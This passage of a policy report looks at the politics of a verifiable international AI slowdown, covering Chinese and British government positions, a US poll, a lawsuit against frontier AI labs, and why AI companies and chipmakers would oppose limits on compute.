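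In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). That month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, ifeng). Neither included an offer to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres, and the latest American chip controls may make Beijing more suspicious of proposals to limit computing power.

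Britain wants the G20, the group of major economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. None of these aims limits chips or training. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government is putting this effort ahead of a British AI law.

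The independent checks could later help verify limits on computing power. But Taiwan isn't a member of the G20, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union, so an agreement on chips would need a different group of countries.

Public opinion is more favourable to a slowdown than government policy is. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Respondents didn't have to weigh a slowdown against its downsides, so the poll is weak evidence of support for a treaty.

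On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. Even a complete victory would restrain only those five companies, so Chinese developers could continue and chipmakers could sell to other customers.

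AI companies' warnings conflict with their business interests. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments connected with a proposed slowdown, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Barnett still expects AI companies to lobby against binding restraint, as they have against other regulation. He also cites a documented case of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

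Chipmakers have even more to lose. Under the MIRI draft, an AI company could keep selling its existing models without fearing that a rival would release a much better one. Nvidia would lose the yearly improvements that persuade customers to replace their chips. It has also promised to buy several years' worth of supplies, and TSMC is investing heavily in new capacity. A cap on chip output would leave some of that capacity without buyers, so both companies would have strong reasons to oppose it or demand compensation.
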